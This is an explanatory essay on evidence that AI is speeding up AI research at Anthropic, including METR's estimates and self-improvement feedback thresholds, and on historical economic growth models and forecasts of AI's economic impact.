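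METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

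For the index to rise twice as fast, research progress has to more than double. Suppose that training compute used to quadruple every year while efficiency tripled, so that *effective compute* grew 12-fold a year. Gaining twice as many points a year would require effective compute to grow 144-fold (12 × 12). If training compute still only quadruples, efficiency has to rise 36-fold instead of threefold. Linch (2026) makes the same point without the numbers in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, noting that AI help doesn't in itself give Anthropic more chips or data.

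METR's result depends on how it analyses the benchmarks and which models it includes. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different analyses, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The same arithmetic shows what each would mean for efficiency:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier pace | Implied growth of efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 3 times |
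| Lowest of the benchmark analyses | 1.1 | about 4 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 | about 8 times |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | about 28 times |
| Highest of the benchmark analyses | 2.9 | about 340 times |

The last figure is hard to believe, which suggests the highest estimate is wrong or an index point no longer represents the same amount of computing. For AI progress as a whole, 1.4 seems more relevant, since one company's progress can speed up because it is catching up with its rivals. But 1.4 may be too low if the comparison included Anthropic's unreleased models but only the public models of other companies.

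In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says that unreleased internal models continue the faster trend in AI progress. He thinks this rules out a level shift, meaning a single step up with Claude Mythos, released in 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. He says someone who looked only at public models could still see only a level shift.

A one-time increase in research effort wouldn't explain a lasting doubling either. If r is 1 and research effort suddenly triples, efficiency at first grows three times as fast, but growth loses most of the extra speed within a year, and efficiency ends up only three times higher than it would otherwise have been. The faster pace lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing. METR believes that this contribution has grown, but that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

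Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR also has reservations about the index, which consists of tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, which allows for more than statistical error.

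The most serious weakness is that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who says the details are commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The redactions weaken the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration more than the claim that the acceleration happened. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of fast progress.

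Anthropic had earlier reached a more cautious conclusion. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic's August risk report said its models had not reached this threshold, and that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring by the time they do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

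### Twelve times as productive

The employees' own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain.

METR has long distrusted such answers. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI reduced the productivity of experienced programmers.

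Still, a 12-fold increase in personal productivity can be consistent with a doubling of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If each input contributes in proportion to its cost, and the number of chips for experiments stays the same, staff who are 12 times as productive raise total research effort by a factor of 2.3. If experiments are the bottleneck, the factor is smaller.

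### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

AI can speed up its own development without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. If each full point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive, which at an r of 1 leads to another 1% rise in efficiency. With the same r, if each point raised productivity by more than 15%, progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding people and chips.

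They then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is well below 15%.

Their conclusion depends on both the 9% figure and the threshold it is compared with. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and if it applies only to staff, who account for a third of research costs, the figure drops to about 3% a point. But an r of 2.1, which follows from tenfold efficiency growth with tripling input, would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would then be enough.

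The November polls came too late for this calculation. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, the gain would exceed the threshold of 15% a point as long as the newer model was less than five points better, or less than two points better after adjusting for staff costs. The authors expected the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had.

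A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. At 9%, each 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, which leads to 0.36%, and so on, totaling about 2.5%. The feedback could more than double the growth of efficiency without any runaway, as long as people and chips kept increasing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself. It also shows that the loop can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, so we can't tell from METR's factor of 1.9 which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

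The strength of the feedback loop can also change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If every doubling of the technology cut this human-only share by 30%, ten doublings would leave less than 3% of the original share. If the share stayed fixed, adding more AI researchers would help less and less. The model covers the bottleneck from human-only tasks but leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

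Progress may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses chips at 50% of their potential. AI can improve this code quickly because each version is easy to time, but it can at most double the code's speed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut the training time of a language model by 1%, which is useful, but sustained progress would require many more such improvements. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next year, although it also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

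Any acceleration could also stay confined to tasks like these. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI developers find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could get better at improving itself, and at mathematics and programming, while its usefulness in hospitals or on building sites grew no faster than before.

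## Economic growth records and forecasts

National economic statistics include hospitals and construction, which AI may speed up last. They also go back far enough to compare AI with earlier technologies, but two such comparisons give conflicting results. The US growth rate has hardly changed in 150 years, while the world growth rate has risen enormously over thousands of years.

### A century and a half at 2%

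The case for continuation rests on Charles Jones's observation, quoted by Conversable Economist, that America's long-run growth rate stayed the same despite inventions from electric light and antibiotics to the internet. But growth has slowed in recent decades. GDP per person grew about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999, and 1.4% since 2000. Growth over the whole period averages almost exactly 2%, so the slowdown is hard to see on a long-run chart. If growth had stayed at 2% after 2000, Americans would now be about 17% richer. If AI raised growth from 1.4% to 2%, an increase of more than 40%, the chart would show only a return to trend.

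Jones's argument depends on how fast the economy would have grown without the inventions, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They divide the economy's work into tasks and consider what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. They estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred. Machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, so most growth comes from automating more tasks.

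This supports the view that AI may be the next technology needed to keep growth going. However, the 87% figure depends on data about which tasks firms automated in which years. Jones and Tonetti got that data by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

In their model's simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation sooner than Jones assumes. The same model can therefore produce a continuation or a break, depending on the assumed speed of automation.

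### Growth over thousands of years

World output grew far more slowly in the distant past than it does now. The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth sped up in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson fitted the data in two ways. One adds the output of the old and new economies, while the other lets them mix, so that a transition can be sudden or gradual.

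| Period of growth | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, mixed economies |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | (part of a gradual transition) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next period, if the pattern repeats | 2.6 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but their estimates for the present differ. Hanson preferred the second, in which the industrial economy overtakes the older one in 2020. Its formula puts world growth that year at the average of the old and new rates, between 5% and 6%. The world economy actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7% a year. The simple sum did better in Hanson's own test too. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth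 century, while the second version predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

His dates for the next transition are even less certain. He assumed that the industrial period would multiply output about as much as earlier periods had. Depending on the version and the period used for comparison, this gave dates including 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066 and 2072. The first three had already passed when he revised the paper.

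Hanson's account also suggests how science could have started the last acceleration. The 15-year doubling of scientific journals that Price found was already under way in 1750, when the world economy took roughly a century to double. A small, fast-growing activity may therefore have changed the growth of the whole economy once it became large enough. AI could do the same, but Hanson warns that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when the size of the surrounding economy limits them. AI companies' revenue is tripling every year, but this is not enough to tell whether AI will change the economy's growth or slow down in this way.

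David Roodman thinks growth sped up continuously. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, and growth is subject to random shocks such as plagues and wars. For example, if every input to production doubles, including technology, output quadruples, because twice the labour and capital produce twice as much and better technology doubles that again. If people reinvest the larger output, each input can triple in the next generation, which raises output ninefold.

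Projected forward from 2019, Roodman's model has economic output becoming infinite in about 2047, give or take 16 years. He takes this as a sign that growth is unstable, since he doesn't believe output can be infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the model projected a collapse instead.

The model also fits modern history less well than ancient history. Nineteenth-century growth was much faster than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier. Earlier models of the same kind have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. When Hanson fitted a similar curve to world output, it reached infinity in 2004.

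Both histories also rely on early data that are mostly reconstructions. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each, so it contains no separate information about production. Hanson has even less data for his hunting period, with only two population estimates before 10,000 BCE. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he concedes that data on the hunting and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

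Better data would probably not overturn the finding that growth is faster now than it was in antiquity. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* uses this finding to make a more modest argument that if nobody fully understands why growth sped up before, it would be unwise to rule out another acceleration. This argument doesn't require accurate estimates of output in 10,000 BCE, but it also doesn't predict when another acceleration would happen.

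Population helps reconcile the long-run and American records. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the last century, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they became richer, which weakened this feedback loop. AI could restore it if a richer economy built more AI systems to do research, although in the growth models such a loop accelerates growth only under demanding conditions.

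### Productivity since 2024

American productivity statistics do not yet show a break. Output per hour outside farming grew 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in August, reports that output per hour was 2.2% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. All three rates are healthy, but the highest was in 2024, before AI agents became widely useful.

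Part of any increase could also come from the computers companies have been buying for AI. Total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes that effect, grew an average of 0.97% a year over the five years to 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The information technology boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

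A jump in productivity growth in a single quarter means little. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported annualised growth of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, but output per hour was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. The same release revised the previous quarter's figure from 3.3% to 4.1%, and a later one revised the 4.9% to 5.2%. An effect from AI of a few tenths of a percentage point would be smaller than some of these revisions.

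### Why faster research would show up late

Research is a small part of the economy, so making it more productive has little direct effect on total output. If research accounts for 3% of GDP and AI doubles the value of what researchers produce at the same cost, GDP rises by 3% once, or about 0.3 percentage points a year if the change takes a decade. A larger effect has to come from people using the discoveries in the rest of the economy.

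Putting a new technology to use takes time, even after any clinical trials are over. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that American factories did not finish switching to electricity until the 1940s, about sixty years after the first power stations opened. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working before electric motors paid off.

Such delays could hide a real break. Suppose research had been adding 1% a year to TFP, and AI permanently doubles the rate of discovery in 2026. If discoveries reach the economy evenly over the following twenty years, the TFP growth rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points a year. It reaches 1.25% in 2031, 1.5% in 2036 and 2% in 2046. Average growth over the first five years would be about 1.13%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary run of good years.

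Total factor productivity has not jumped, which is weak evidence against a break in science but stronger evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the wider economy.

### A century in a decade

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Dario Amodei made one of the best-known optimistic forecasts in October 2024, when he suggested that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. Techno-Science reports that in January 2026 he extended this forecast to science and the economy more generally.

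The five to ten years in Amodei's forecast begin only when sufficiently capable AI arrives, so the forecast is hard to test now. One of his shorter-term forecasts was too early, though not absurd. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Their main reason is that the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing many times faster than the number of human researchers, which grows a few percent a year. If AI becomes good enough to replace human researchers, total research effort should therefore rise sharply.

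Under the idea production function, with λ at 1, β at 3 and technology normally growing 1.3% a year, research input would have to increase tenfold immediately and then grow about 48% a year to meet the forecast. By the end of the decade it would be nearly 500 times as large as at the start. The number of AI systems might grow that fast, but laboratories and clinical trials almost certainly could not. For the forecast to hold, AI would therefore have to need far fewer experiments per discovery, or automate the experiments as well.

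### Acemoglu's small gains

At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take over by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI takes over 5% of tasks and cuts their cost by 15%, costs across the economy fall by 0.75%.

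The result depends heavily on the inputs. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* explains that Acemoglu assumed AI could do only about 5% of tasks more cheaply than workers, based partly on research from 2023, when AI was less capable. If the share were 25% and the cost saving 30%, the same method would give 7.5%, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got a similar figure by replacing some of Acemoglu's inputs. Karger and colleagues give Aghion and Bunel's full range as 0.5 to 1.3 points.

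Acemoglu also left out faster scientific discovery, which he considered unlikely to matter within ten years (*Impact of AI on Science Part 2* quotes the passage). The mathematical results of 2026 suggest he was too cautious about discovery itself. His TFP forecast could still be roughly accurate even if AI has already changed the growth rate of science, because few discoveries made late in the decade will have spread through the economy by 2034.

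*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two higher forecasts from 2023. Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected it to add 2.8. With TFP growth at 0.97%, AI is unlikely to have had an effect of either size so far, but both forecasts were for many years ahead and depended on businesses adopting AI widely.

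### What panels of forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked several groups for forecasts under the same conditions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Each gave an overall forecast and another for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and autonomous researchers do years of research in months or even days.

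The table gives median forecasts of average annual growth. The first figure in each cell is the overall forecast and the second is for the rapid scenario.

| Group | GDP, 2025–2029 | GDP, 2045–2049 | TFP, five years to 2030 | TFP, five years to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 1.2% / 2.0% | 1.5% / 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 1.2% / 1.9% | 1.7% / 2.5% |
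| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 2.2% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 1.3% / 2.5% |

Even in a rapid scenario where AI does years of research in months, the typical economist expects total factor productivity growth only to return to about its post-war rate of 2% by 2030 and slightly exceed it by 2050. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. They expect many people to leave the workforce in this scenario, which would hold down GDP even if technology improved quickly.

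The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. The economists' typical 80% range for GDP growth in the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7% by 2050. On average, they see a 14% chance that the rapid scenario will best describe 2030, and a 61% chance that either it or a moderate scenario with substantial AI progress will.

Karger and colleagues found that respondents disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how quickly AI would improve. Those who expected the fastest growth tended to think that AI would bring major scientific breakthroughs, and that these would outweigh the obstacles to growth.

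Forecasters of this kind have underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. But that forecast was about AI's abilities, and the panel's economic forecasts can't be scored until 2030 at the earliest.
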